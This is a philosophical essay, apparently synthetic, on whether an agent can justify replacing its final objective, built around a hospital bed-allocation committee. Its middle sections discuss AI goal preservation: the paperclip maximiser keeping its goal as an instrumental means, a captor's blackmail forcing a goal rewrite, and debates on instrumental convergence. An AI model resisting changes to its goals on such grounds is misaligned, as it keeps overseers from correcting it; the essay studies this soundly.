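# Justifying a change of objective without a higher-order criterion

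## What has to be justified when an agent changes its objective?

Practical reason is the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do. We mostly use it to choose means, such as which train to take or which treatment to try, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it also applies to the aims those means serve. Agents do change their aims. People lose or find a faith, charities rewrite their missions, and someone who has spent twenty years building a business concludes that it was never worth building. Such an agent usually thinks the new aim is better than the old one. But judging one aim better than another seems to require a standard, and a standard for judging aims looks a lot like another aim. A standard of this kind, distinct from the aims being compared, is called a higher-order criterion. Philosophers of practical reason still debate whether an agent can justify a change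 of aim without one.

### Final and instrumental objectives

An instrumental objective is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. A final objective is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and the word "objective" without an adjective means the final kind. (Philosophers mostly say "end" and "final end".)

"Helps with" covers more than causing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often count anything that may help bring about an end as a means. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, but playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it. A person can also want something both as an end and as a means, as when she values her health for itself and because it lets her work. An agent also doesn't need to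 have exactly one final objective. Richardson's *Ends in deliberation* (1994) treats finality as a matter of degree, so some ends regulate or override others, at least in certain contexts, even if no single end governs them all.

### The hospital committee

A hospital has fewer intensive-care beds than patients who need them, and a committee decides who gets a bed. The committee aims to save the most lives because its members think that is what the beds are for, not because it protects the hospital's reputation or keeps costs down.

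One winter a single bed comes free. A nineteen-year-old would need it for two weeks. Two patients in their late eighties would need it for one week each, one after the other, and neither is likely to live much beyond the following year. Anyone who does not get the bed will die. The committee follows its aim and gives the bed to the two older patients, but several members are convinced afterwards that they have done wrong. At the next meeting one of them proposes that the committee aim to save the most years of life instead. Another objects that this would be wrong too, because the committee would repeatedly pass over people with chronic illnesses, who have fewer years ahead of them. Nobody on the committee knows how to settle the disagreement.

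### Means, specification and replacement

Much of what a committee might call a change of aim is only a change of means. Suppose the members discover that their chart for predicting survival works badly, and they switch to a better one. Many of their decisions will change, but they still aim to save the most lives, and that aim is the whole justification for the new chart.

A different kind of change makes a vague objective more definite. "Save the most lives" does not settle whether a patient who leaves intensive care alive but dies on the ward nine days later counts as saved. The committee might decide that a life is saved if the patient is alive a year later. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this relation specification and distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from reasoning about means. The older objective partly justifies the new one, since it limits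 what can count as a more definite version of it. But it does not determine which of the remaining versions to choose (alive after a month, after a year, after five). Richardson (1994), in *Sources and limits*, justifies that choice by how well a specification fits within a system of norms that support one another and that the agent finds acceptable on reflection.

The committee member who wants to count years instead proposes replacing the old objective with another. Garver, reviewing Richardson's book for the journal *Informal Logic*, gives an everyday example. Someone sets out to become a doctor, but the more he sees of medicine, the better law school looks. If he only ever wanted a good living, he has changed his means. Garver, however, describes him as dropping his initial end for one he now sees as better, and this use of "better" needs explaining.

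It can be hard to tell whether an objective has been specified or replaced. A member might insist that the committee had years of life in mind all along. One way to check is to ask whether the new version allows anything that every fair reading of the old one ruled out. Giving the bed to the nineteen-year-old saves one life where the committee could have saved two, and no fair reading of "the most lives" allows that, so this is a replacement. The check works less well on an objective as loose as "do good for our patients", because almost anything could pass for a specification of it.

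Replacement is the hard case because the agent can no longer use the old objective to justify the change. The members can justify adopting a better chart by pointing to the lives it will save, but giving up counting lives is a worse choice by that same measure.

### Causes and justifications

An agent can also acquire a new objective without any justification, for example through age, a drug or a persuasive friend. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) considers a woman who is enthusiastic about some prospect because someone has given her a drug. He thinks we should hesitate to say that the prospect is dear to her heart, and suggests asking how she would feel about it sober, awake and in a cool hour.

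Fehige also distinguishes more generally between what causes an action and what gives someone a reason for it. If scientists found that a quivering of his pineal gland caused him to act in some way, the quivering would not give him a reason to act that way. Even if the cause were a thought, such as the thought that the action would maximise the number of garden chairs in the world, that alone would not make the action reasonable.

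His examples concern actions, but the distinction between explaining and justifying also applies to changes of objective. If a forceful and well-liked new chair talks the committee into counting years, her charm may explain the change, but the justification would have to come from her arguments for counting years, and the members would have to be able to defend those arguments after she left the room. A change can be both explained and justified, because hearing a good argument is also a cause. New information does not guarantee a justification either. A man who survives a car crash may lose all interest in his career. He has certainly learned something about cars and about luck, but not obviously anything against careers. A formal model of preference change could describe his shift accurately without settling whether it was an improvement.

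### The three-way choice

Schmidtz (2008) points out in *Choosing Ends* that we criticise the choice of an instrumental end by asking whether pursuing it really helps to secure the further end. The final end in a chain of ends cannot be justified in this way, because there is no further end for it to serve.

Suppose someone asks the reforming member why years of life are a better aim than lives. She answers that what matters is how much good living the hospital makes possible. She now has a standard for comparing the two aims, and her colleague can ask what supports it. She can respond in three ways.

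- **A further standard supports it.** Her colleague can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end. The committee never gets to the bottom of its justification.
- **It supports itself.** Perhaps her standard does come out best when she measures standards by the good living they make possible. But a rival can play the same game. By the measure of lives saved, aiming at lives wins; by the measure of years saved, aiming at years wins. A test that every candidate can pass by its own lights does not favour any of them.
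- **Nothing supports it.** She simply holds it. In that case the justification for the change rests on something for which she can offer no justification, and her colleague may wonder how it differs from a change that merely came over her.

Sceptics in antiquity pressed much the same choice against claims to knowledge, so the difficulty is not peculiar to aims.

Some philosophers accept an unsupported stopping point without regarding it as a defeat. Richardson rejects what he calls "normative foundationalism", the view that deliberation about ends has normative force only if that force comes from an ultimate end that is not itself up for deliberation. His main reply in *Sources and limits* is to promise realistic examples in which people do deliberate about an ultimate end. In a passage that Garver quotes, Richardson adds that such argument doesn't have to stop at any particular place, and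 that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", rather than some ultimate principle. This is a believable description of how committees end their deliberations, but it doesn't explain what would make one stopping point better than another.

### Instrumentalism, the default answer

Many philosophers would say that the committee was looking for something that does not exist. Fehige describes instrumentalism as the doctrine that people can choose the means to their ends more or less rationally, but that the ends themselves cannot be more or less rational. His one qualification is that reason may favour one end over another when the choice affects how far we attain our ends.

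The classic source is David Hume's *Treatise* (1739–40). For Hume, reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it purports to represent the world, but a passion represents nothing and so cannot be false. When a passion does not rest on a false belief and the person chooses sufficient means, he writes, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it". It is therefore not contrary to reason, he says, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality reports that many philosophers read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason rather than an instrumentalist, because even when someone picks hopeless means to an end, he finds the fault in the false belief and not in the choice. Fehige's statement is therefore safer to work with.

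Instrumentalists can correct the committee's facts about survival and point out conflicts among its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of a desire for leisure that would frustrate someone's professional success, which matters more to her, so by her own standards she should restrain that desire. Similarly, if the committee cares most about public trust, and counting years would destroy that trust, then it has an instrumentalist reason to keep counting lives. This kind of criticism depends on some stronger aim staying fixed, so it can't settle a dispute about what the committee should care about most.

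The view is the default partly because it assumes so little. Criticising an end as such apparently requires values that do not depend on what anyone wants, and many philosophers doubt that such values fit a scientific picture of the world. The demand to take suitable means to one's ends, by contrast, can look like the only uncontroversial demand of practical reason. A well-known reply, which the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits to Jean Hampton, is that this demand is itself an objective norm, one that applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. An instrumentalist who accepts the demand therefore already accepts one standard that does not depend on what the agent wants, and needs a further argument for accepting no others. The reply does not show that there are any standards for ends.

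Those who do believe in such standards usually appeal to independent value. On their view, a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war has no reason to press the button, even if pressing it would efficiently satisfy that desire, because the war would not be worth having. That verdict is easy to accept, but in the committee's case both sides think they are pursuing what is valuable, so an appeal to value restates their disagreement.

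### The proposal, and two senses of "ranking"

The proposal is that an agent can justify a new objective by showing that it systematises the evidence better than the old one did. The evidence consists of considered verdicts, which are careful judgements about particular cases, such as the members' conviction that they wronged the nineteen-year-old. An objective systematises these verdicts by accounting for many of them with a few general principles. People already use standards such as simplicity and fit to judge how well evidence supports a theory, so the hope is that the agent can use the same standards to judge the new objective better without appealing to a further objective.

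If this works, ends are open to rational assessment, and instrumentalism is false. How much it would achieve depends on the kind of ranking it yields. A total order is a consistent ranking in which, of any two items, one is better or they are equal. Height ranks people this way. A partial order is also consistent, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, we can order boxes by whether one fits inside another. A shoebox fits inside a packing crate, but a long flat box and a short deep one may each fail to fit inside the other, and this does not make them the same size. If objectives form a total order, the committee can in principle always learn whether counting years is better than counting lives, worse, or equally good. With only a partial order, the committee might collect all the evidence, reason about it flawlessly, and find that none of the three holds.

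## Why does judging an objective seem to require another objective?

The committee will almost certainly reject the proposal to count years of life if it judges by its present aim, and the members would have to justify any other standard they used. Writers on artificial intelligence have stated the first difficulty most clearly, because they can stipulate an agent with exactly one final objective.

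### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, supposes that something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. Since it has not yet changed its goal, its only criterion is the number of paperclips. It therefore asks whether keeping its goal or switching will lead to more paperclips. Switching to preserving ecosystems will usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal.

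This instrumental reason for keeping one's objective unchanged is called goal integrity. The machine wants paperclips, and a future self that also wants paperclips is a useful means of getting them, even if the machine has no attachment to the goal as such. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are picked at random, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires.

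Suppose that next year the committee would save 400 lives if it kept counting lives, and 370 if it counted years of life instead. The change would be worse by the committee's present aim, because it would save 30 fewer lives. The reforming member can reply that the hospital would gain 2,000 years of life, but a committee that cared only about the number of lives would not see that as a reason to change.

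Goal integrity has exceptions, and Häggström gives a vivid one. A still more powerful machine, whose own goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It orders the maximiser to adopt the ecosystem goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that this seems to fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory partly motivated by the hope of making agents immune to blackmail.)

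So an agent with one simple goal can have a good reason to give it up, but that reason comes entirely from the old goal. The maximiser never concludes that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Similarly, if a donor offered the hospital ten more beds on condition that it count years instead of lives, the committee could accept in order to save more lives. The member who thinks that years are what matter would then win the vote without having persuaded anyone.

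### Is goal integrity true by definition?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine, if it was so intelligent, couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals for that reason. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a goal that is worthier by such-and-such a measure, and then pursue that one".

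Given this answer, nothing the machine does could count against the claim that agents never abandon a final goal because another is worthier. If the machine keeps its goal, or switches in order to get more paperclips, the claim holds. If it switches because the new goal seems worthier, we conclude that we had misdescribed the old one. This makes the claim true by definition, so we can't use it to learn whether any actual agent has a goal of the fixed kind.

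A better version of the claim requires us to identify the goal before we see what the agent does. The captor in the ultimatum does this by reading source code. If the code ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips, and the machine always acts on that ranking, then it won't switch goals on grounds of worth. This result holds for machines of this design, but it doesn't transfer easily to people. Häggström himself thinks it is debatable whether people have final goals at all, and he suggests that our habit of trying out different ones may be a symptom of confusion rather than intelligence. He may be right, but if the committee members have no fixed final goal, then goal integrity doesn't prevent them from revising the goals they do have.

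Häggström later concedes that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity", since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. He says three things would have to be true for the theory to fail: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act accordingly. He doubts that all three hold, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

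Redescribing the old goal would not help the committee. Even if its aim had always been "save the most lives until we find something worthier", the members would still have to decide what "worthier" means, which is the question they started with.

### Is it irrational to let an objective lapse?

Häggström's argument assumes that an agent fails to serve its objective if it drops that objective. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal doesn't make the agent fail to take the means to a goal it still has.

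A critic on the forum LessWrong tested this with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this and doesn't press the button. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires. On the second she does nothing, but by then she no longer has the goal. The three philosophers would say she was never instrumentally irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still had the goal and knew her choice would prevent her from achieving it.

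Southan, discussing a similar example about a woman who gives up a goal of eating cake, answers that she "fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal'". This is plausible for cake. Someone who plans to have cake tomorrow usually wants it only on condition that she will still feel like it, so she loses nothing if her appetite goes in the night. It is less plausible for Marian, who wants the wall to be blue, and not merely to be blue if she still cares. A participant in the same discussion expressed the difference with two formulas. Let V<sub>t</sub> be the agent's values at time t, s<sub>t</sub> the state of the world at that time, and t<sub>0</sub> the present. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

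$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The first agent judges the whole future by the values it has now, so it has a reason to keep them. The second has no such reason, because it judges each moment by the values it will have then. But the participant pointed out that the second agent would want to rewrite itself immediately to have goals that are very easy to achieve. The committee resembles the first agent, because its members want patients to survive next year whether or not the committee still cares about survival by then.

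The critic seems to have the stronger argument about objectives like Marian's. But even if the timing argument works, it shows only, as Southan says, that changing one's goal need not be instrumentally irrational. An agent would then be free to switch from counting lives to counting years, or the reverse, or from either to counting paperclips. The reforming member wants to show that her aim is better, and permission to adopt it doesn't show that.

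### What an agent can learn about its objective

Häggström wrote his paper in reply to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), who think that intelligence itself should lead an agent to question its goals. Theorists define superintelligence as exceeding human ability in virtually every domain of interest, which includes ethical reasoning. A machine that could reason about ethics better than we do would presumably notice that making paperclips doesn't justify killing everyone. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They ask why it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing people is bad, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

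Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence, for example, makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that "bad" can only mean "leading to fewer wins" to the Go machine, and that killing people is not bad in that sense if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" instead meant "increasing the suffering in the world", the machine could agree that killing people is bad and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

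The second half of this reply is stronger, because a true belief about suffering doesn't obviously move an agent that is indifferent to suffering. The first half assumes that the machine has no notion of "better" apart from its own goal, which Müller and Cannon would deny. Häggström recognises this, which leads him to consider objective moral truths.

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) argues against the assumption that an agent's goals are separate from its understanding of the world. Part of the argument concerns what a goal means. It uses an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paperclip once a paperclip-maximising machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. If the machine concluded that it doesn't, it would have no reason to turn the universe into bent wire. Its goal would still be to maximise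 paperclips, but it would behave quite differently.

### A goal that no longer applies

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, formally treats a more extreme case, in which new knowledge leaves the old goal undefined. He imagines an agent whose goal depends on the movement of atoms, such as keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model of the world may contain no atoms. Häggström's question of whether keeping or changing the goal would better serve that goal now has no answer, because the agent can't yet tell what would count as keeping it.

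De Blanc's solution is to translate the old goal into the new model. The old goal assigns a value to each state in the old model. If the agent can match each new state to an old one, or to a probability distribution over several old ones, it can use the old values to value the new states. De Blanc therefore needs a way to choose the best match.

His method looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. The agent translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. If the translations are good, the result is close to the new model's direct prediction. The agent runs the same check in the opposite direction, and also compares the observations the two models predict. De Blanc adds up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution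 approximates another, and searches for the translations that minimize the total.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the method matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

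Here a standard other than the agent's old goal guides the change in what it pursues. The standard measures how well two models predict each other, not what is worth having. But it selects the new goal most similar to the old one, even if another goal would be better, so using it is closer to specifying a vague aim than to replacing one. The standard also needs its own support. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and judges its result by intuition. He admits that one could, at a stretch, say the agent should stop a step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it had thought.

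### Values above goals

Totschnig's second argument concerns whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. He holds that a goal gets its authority from some value it is supposed to further. An agent with a general understanding of the world would recognise this and drop a goal that no value supported. On this account, the paperclip maximiser would eventually ask what value making paperclips furthers.

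If he is right, an agent can criticise its final goals. But it does so by appealing to something higher, so his argument relies on a higher-order criterion instead of showing how to do without one. He also has to show that a machine that understands how people justify their goals by their values would seek such a justification for its own. It might not, just as an anthropologist can understand a ritual without taking part in it.

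Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She thinks artificial agents may well change their goals, partly because no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent that would never knowingly alter its goal might still choose an action that happens to alter it. This is true, but it explains the change without justifying it, just as a crash might explain why a man lost interest in his career. She also notes that AI researchers often represent a goal as something an agent either has or has not achieved, such as having enough paperclips, rather than as a quantity to maximise. An agent that already has enough paperclips, and can count on keeping them, might adopt a goal about ecosystems without compromising its old one. But the old goal would give it no reason to choose ecosystems over anything else, and Dennis reports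 that researchers have no widely agreed mechanism for giving such an agent new goals.

She then considers a hierarchy in which higher goals adjust lower ones. For example, a machine's top goal might be serving humanity, with making paperclips below it. When there are enough paperclips, the higher goal replaces the lower one with something more useful. Many people would regard such a machine as fully autonomous. But Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the top goal is the real final goal, and the machine can't alter or drop it. The same objection would apply to any new level added above it.

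### Desires about desires

Philosophers discussed this problem in people well before they discussed it in machines. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. A smoker may also want not to be moved by her desire for a cigarette, and she can use this second-order desire to assess the first. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, asks why we should accept the second-order desire as an authority. If the smoker can question her craving, she can also question her wish to be rid of it, and she would then need a third-order desire to assess the second, and so on.

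Frankfurt thought a person could end such a series "without cutting it off arbitrarily" by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. In his view, by committing herself decisively she decides that no further questions about her higher-order desires remain. Piper answers that a person can't decide this. If the matter is unresolved, an attentive observer will still see questions about it, however resolute the person feels. Piper compares stopping out of tiredness to refusing to listen to someone in an argument, which doesn't settle who has won.

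Her objection also bears on Richardson's suggestion that the deliberator declares deliberation closed. The committee's chair can end the meeting at six, and may have good reasons to, such as a patient who needs the bed tonight. But those are reasons to stop discussing the aim, and they would apply equally whichever aim the committee favored at six.

Piper also argues that the regress would leave people unable to commit themselves to anything, since they could always doubt the desire they were acting on. People do act with conviction, so she concludes that Frankfurt's picture is psychologically inaccurate. This argument is less persuasive, because people's conviction may come from not raising such doubts rather than from being able to resolve them.

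Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), tried to avoid the regress by making values the standard instead of higher-order desires. He divided motivation between appetite and reason. Reason produces judgements about the principles and ends that a person, in a cool and honest moment, would say define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". In his view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Likewise, the committee's members discuss whether the nineteen-year-old should have had the bed, and hardly ever discuss their own wants.

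Piper replies that calling a life defensible doesn't make it so. If a person most enjoys howling at the moon, Watson's description allows howling to define the good, fulfilling and defensible life for her. We would want reasons for accepting her values, and then reasons for accepting those reasons, so Piper concludes that Watson has moved the regress from desires to values without ending it. Piper adds that a person divided between reason and appetite must also settle which has authority, and that Watson assumes the answer.

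Watson can partly defend himself by saying that judgements can be supported in ways that desires can't. A judgement that something is worth doing can be mistaken in a way that a craving can't, and we are used to giving evidence for judgements. But he would still have to say what the evidence is and what makes it good. Piper sets a demanding condition on any answer. The criteria must be independent of both the desires we have and the desires we should have, because they are partly meant to explain why we should have certain desires and not others.

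### Objectives that endorse themselves

A standard at the top of the series might need no higher standard if it applied to itself. Elsewhere in her book, Piper describes a highest-order desire of this kind, for "sufficiency and wholeness". Every desire, including this one, is by definition an instance of it, so there can be no higher one. This would end the series, but it wouldn't justify choosing that standard over its rivals, which may also meet their own criteria.

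We can see this by adding years of life to the earlier figures for the hospital.

| | Lives saved | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| If the committee aims at lives | 400 | 6,000 |
| If the committee aims at years | 370 | 8,000 |

Suppose an agent could pursue either of two objectives. Each objective would be better served if the agent pursued it than if the agent pursued the other. These two results don't conflict, because they are comparisons on different scales. But since the same is true of both objectives, it can't be what makes either one better than the other.

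Lives wins by thirty lives and years wins by two thousand years. Although two thousand is the larger number, we can't say which margin is larger without a rate of exchange between lives and years. Anyone with an agreed rate would already have a further standard for comparing the two aims.

Some objectives fail the test of self-endorsement, because adopting a different objective would serve them better. In Häggström's ultimatum, switching to the ecosystem goal leads to more paperclips than keeping the paperclip goal. But this depends on the captor's threat, and without the threat the paperclip goal would pass the test again. Failing the test can give an agent an instrumental reason to change its objective in particular circumstances, but neither failing nor passing shows whether the objective was worth having.

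### Gershman's subjective function

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes something specific for the top of the hierarchy. He asks how people and machines could generate their own goals, and proposes that they choose them using a "subjective function", a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own internal state. His main candidate is expected prediction error, which is roughly how much better than expected the agent will do if it pursues a given goal.

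Suppose an agent receives a reward when it reaches some goal. At each moment t it has an estimate, written $\hat{V}$, of how much reward lies ahead, counting later rewards for less. The prediction error at that moment is the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at time t, s<sub>t</sub> is the agent's situation at that time, and γ is a number below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. The expected prediction error U is the discounted sum of these differences over the future:

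$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_0 + \gamma\,\delta_1 + \gamma^2\,\delta_2 + \cdots\big] = V(s_0) - \hat{V}(s_0)$$

The last step works because every estimate except the first appears twice in the sum with opposite signs and cancels, as long as the agent doesn't update its estimates during the calculation. This leaves the true value V of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how this selects goals. If someone always finishes the crossword and knows it, its true value and her estimate might both be 0.9, so it scores zero. Flying by flapping her arms also scores zero, because its true value and her estimate are both zero. If learning to ride a unicycle is worth 0.6 and she expects only 0.2, it scores 0.4, so she chooses it. Once she rides well and knows how well, the score falls to zero and she looks for another goal. Gershman also considers mixing this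 score with ordinary value, so that an agent with nothing left to learn would still prefer more rewarding options.

He writes that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as "good" as any other. He nevertheless gives five intuitive criteria for preferring some of them:

- The agent should come to achieve a broad range of goals and not cycle endlessly among a few.
- It should widen that range efficiently, by choosing goals within reach and moving on once it has achieved them.
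- It should be able to reuse the calculations it already makes when pursuing a goal.
- It should not be able to satisfy the function by deceiving itself, for example by declaring every state infinitely rewarding.
- The function should not depend heavily on awkward design choices, such as whether to count hunger as part of the agent's situation.

Expected prediction error does well on several of these criteria. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect reward everywhere, and its score would drop to zero. But we can also ask what supports the criteria. Gershman defends breadth because general intelligence is thought to require it, though he grants that specialists may do well in their niches. He defends the reuse of calculations by appealing to parsimony, and on self-deception he remarks that creatures who enjoy falling off cliffs don't survive long. These reasons are sensible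 for someone who wants to build a versatile learner that lasts. Someone who wanted a reliable machine for allocating hospital beds would choose different criteria, and nothing in the theory would show that she was wrong.

Using the function would also lead the committee to strange choices. After decades of counting lives, the members know quite accurately how well they do it, so that aim scores close to zero. Counting years is new, and it scores higher if they would be better at it than they expect. Any other unfamiliar task at which they underrated themselves would also score higher, including giving the beds to patients in alphabetical order. Once they had mastered the new aim, its score would fall too, and they would have reason to drop it.

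Gershman's project is to explain how agents select goals and to design machines that keep learning, so this complaint would be unfair to it. He accepts that the goals can be arbitrary, and cites a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. But the function still can't be used to justify a change of final objective. Gershman notes that any two-level system of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary one-level system with a larger set of possible states. He prefers two levels because they make the computation easier and seem psychologically realistic. The standard that selects the lower goals stays fixed as they change, as in Dennis's hierarchy.

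### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz's approach is more promising, because his higher end can disappear once it is achieved. He imagines a teenager called Kate who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. He calls this kind of end maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate achieves hers by choosing surgery, and from then on she may practise surgery entirely for its own sake.

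The argument depends on a distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it. If surgery were only a means to prestige, Kate would lose her reason to operate as soon as she stopped caring about prestige. But she chose surgery because she wanted to settle on a career, and that need not be her reason for continuing. Schmidtz gives himself as another example. He may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get an academic job, and he might still want to write after he retires. So an agent can choose a final end as a means to something else and still pursue it for its own sake.

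This raises the question of what justifies the maieutic end. Schmidtz regards ends such as finding a career or a spouse as parts of a general end of finding things to live for. In his first model, we take that general end as given. In the second, finding things to live for strengthens our will to survive, so we have a reason to look for them if we want to survive. The wish to survive is itself taken as given. In the third, once Kate has things to live for, she needs to survive in order to pursue them, so her wish to survive is no longer just an instinct. Each end now helps justify the other. Schmidtz denies that this circle is vicious, because its links are empirical claims. For example, having a vocation might or might not make people more determined to stay alive.

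Schmidtz also discusses Frankfurt's later view that a person can't ask what to care about unless he already cares about some things. Schmidtz agrees that we need a fairly stable starting point, but not that we need to keep it. He compares it to a launching pad, which is no longer needed once the rocket has left. An agent could assess one of its ends while holding others steady, and assess those others later.

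Even so, the circle explains why Kate should have some final end better than it explains why she should have this one. Any end she cared about enough would complete the same kind of circle. A woman who lived to howl at the moon would need to survive to howl, and howling would give her something to live for. Schmidtz knows that every career would satisfy the wish to have a career, so he compares ends by how much they give a person to live for. He asks whether the pursuit feels important, whether it suits her talents, whether it is hard enough to hold her interest without overwhelming her, and whether it leaves her able to care about other things. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so medicine is the better choice. A drug habit would be a poor choice because it would damage her ability to pursue anything else.

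This is good advice about careers, and it shows that people can compare final ends without a formula. But the comparison relies on a higher-order criterion, how much an end gives someone to live for, and Schmidtz says we can't avoid applying it subjectively. He worries about a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with chess partly because it has withered his capacity to enjoy anything else. He answers that the grandmaster may have less to live for than he could have had, which applies the same criterion over a longer period. When the criterion doesn't decide between the options, Schmidtz thinks a person can rationally pick one and hope to grow into it, because at some point staying undecided does too much harm.

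Unlike the teenage Kate, the hospital committee already has an objective. Counting lives gives its members as much to do as counting years would, and seems just as important to them. If they lost all enthusiasm for counting lives, Schmidtz's account could explain why they should look for another aim, but it would not follow that anything was wrong with the old one. He says he has tried to show how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". The members who think they wronged the nineteen-year-old object to the end itself, and they base their objection on what happened to a patient.

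## How can one objective systematise the evidence better than another?

The members who think they wronged the nineteen-year-old can test their aim much as scientists test a theory. Scientists work out what the theory implies and compare that with what they have observed.

The proposal is strongest when it treats an objective as this kind of theory. An objective implies what to do in particular cases, and the agent can compare these implications with verdicts it has reached separately about the same cases. One objective systematises the evidence better than another if it accounts for more of the verdicts with no more principles, or for the same verdicts with fewer principles.

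The members must have formed some of their beliefs about patients separately from their aim. If they had derived all of them from it, every verdict would agree with the aim and nothing could count against it. The paperclip maximiser is in this position, because all its opinions about what to do come from counting paperclips. The proposal therefore applies only to agents who have an aim and also have convictions about cases that they did not derive from it.

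### Kinds of evidence for an objective

The clearest kind of evidence is a considered judgement. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) sets strict conditions for such judgements. The judge must be safe from the consequences of her decision and have nothing to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind, and she must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing. She must feel certain, and other competent judges must generally decide similar cases the same way. She must not have reached her judgement by consciously applying an ethical principle, because using the judgement to test that principle would then be circular.

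The verdict about the nineteen-year-old does well on the last condition, since the members reached it despite their principle. It does less well on agreement, because only some members share it. Before relying on it heavily, they could find out how committees at other hospitals judge similar cases.

An agent's particular desires might also count. Kriegel argues in *Justifying Desires* that having a desire is enough to give a person a prima facie reason for action, one that other reasons can outweigh. If he is right, someone's wish to play the guitar this evening already counts a little in favour of a life with music in it. Rawls is more cautious, saying that a competent judge must not treat his own preferences as the measure of what other people's interests are worth. The two views are fairly easy to combine, because a person's desires seem relevant to choosing her own career, while a committee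 member's desires don't seem relevant to deciding who gets a bed. The committee member might want the bed for her neighbour and still judge that a stranger should have it.

Felt responses are a third kind of evidence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Michael Smith takes from Bernard Williams the idea that we can criticise someone who doesn't want the world to be a certain way but would if she vividly imagined it. Smith interprets this as a demand for coherence. If imagining something pleases a person because of what it is like in itself, she should also be disposed to bring it about when she can. A committee member who has only seen survival figures might imagine ten more years of life without consciousness and find that nothing about the prospect appeals to her. That would be some evidence against counting those years.

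The last kind of evidence is the experience of pursuing an objective. Rawls thought we know best what an interest is worth when we have experienced the goods in question, and that imagination is the substitute when we haven't. The woman who spent twenty years building a business knows things about that aim that her younger self could only guess. But she has not spent twenty years on the alternatives, and exhaustion can make almost any aim look worthless. Her experience is more useful once she has turned it into verdicts about particular choices, such as that it was a mistake to miss her daughter's school years to open a third warehouse.

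### Rawls's procedure and reflective equilibrium

Rawls begins by selecting judges who have ordinary intelligence, know the facts, are willing to hear reasons and watch for their own biases, and sympathise with the interests at stake. He doesn't select them by the principles they accept, because he wants to use their judgements to support some principles over others.

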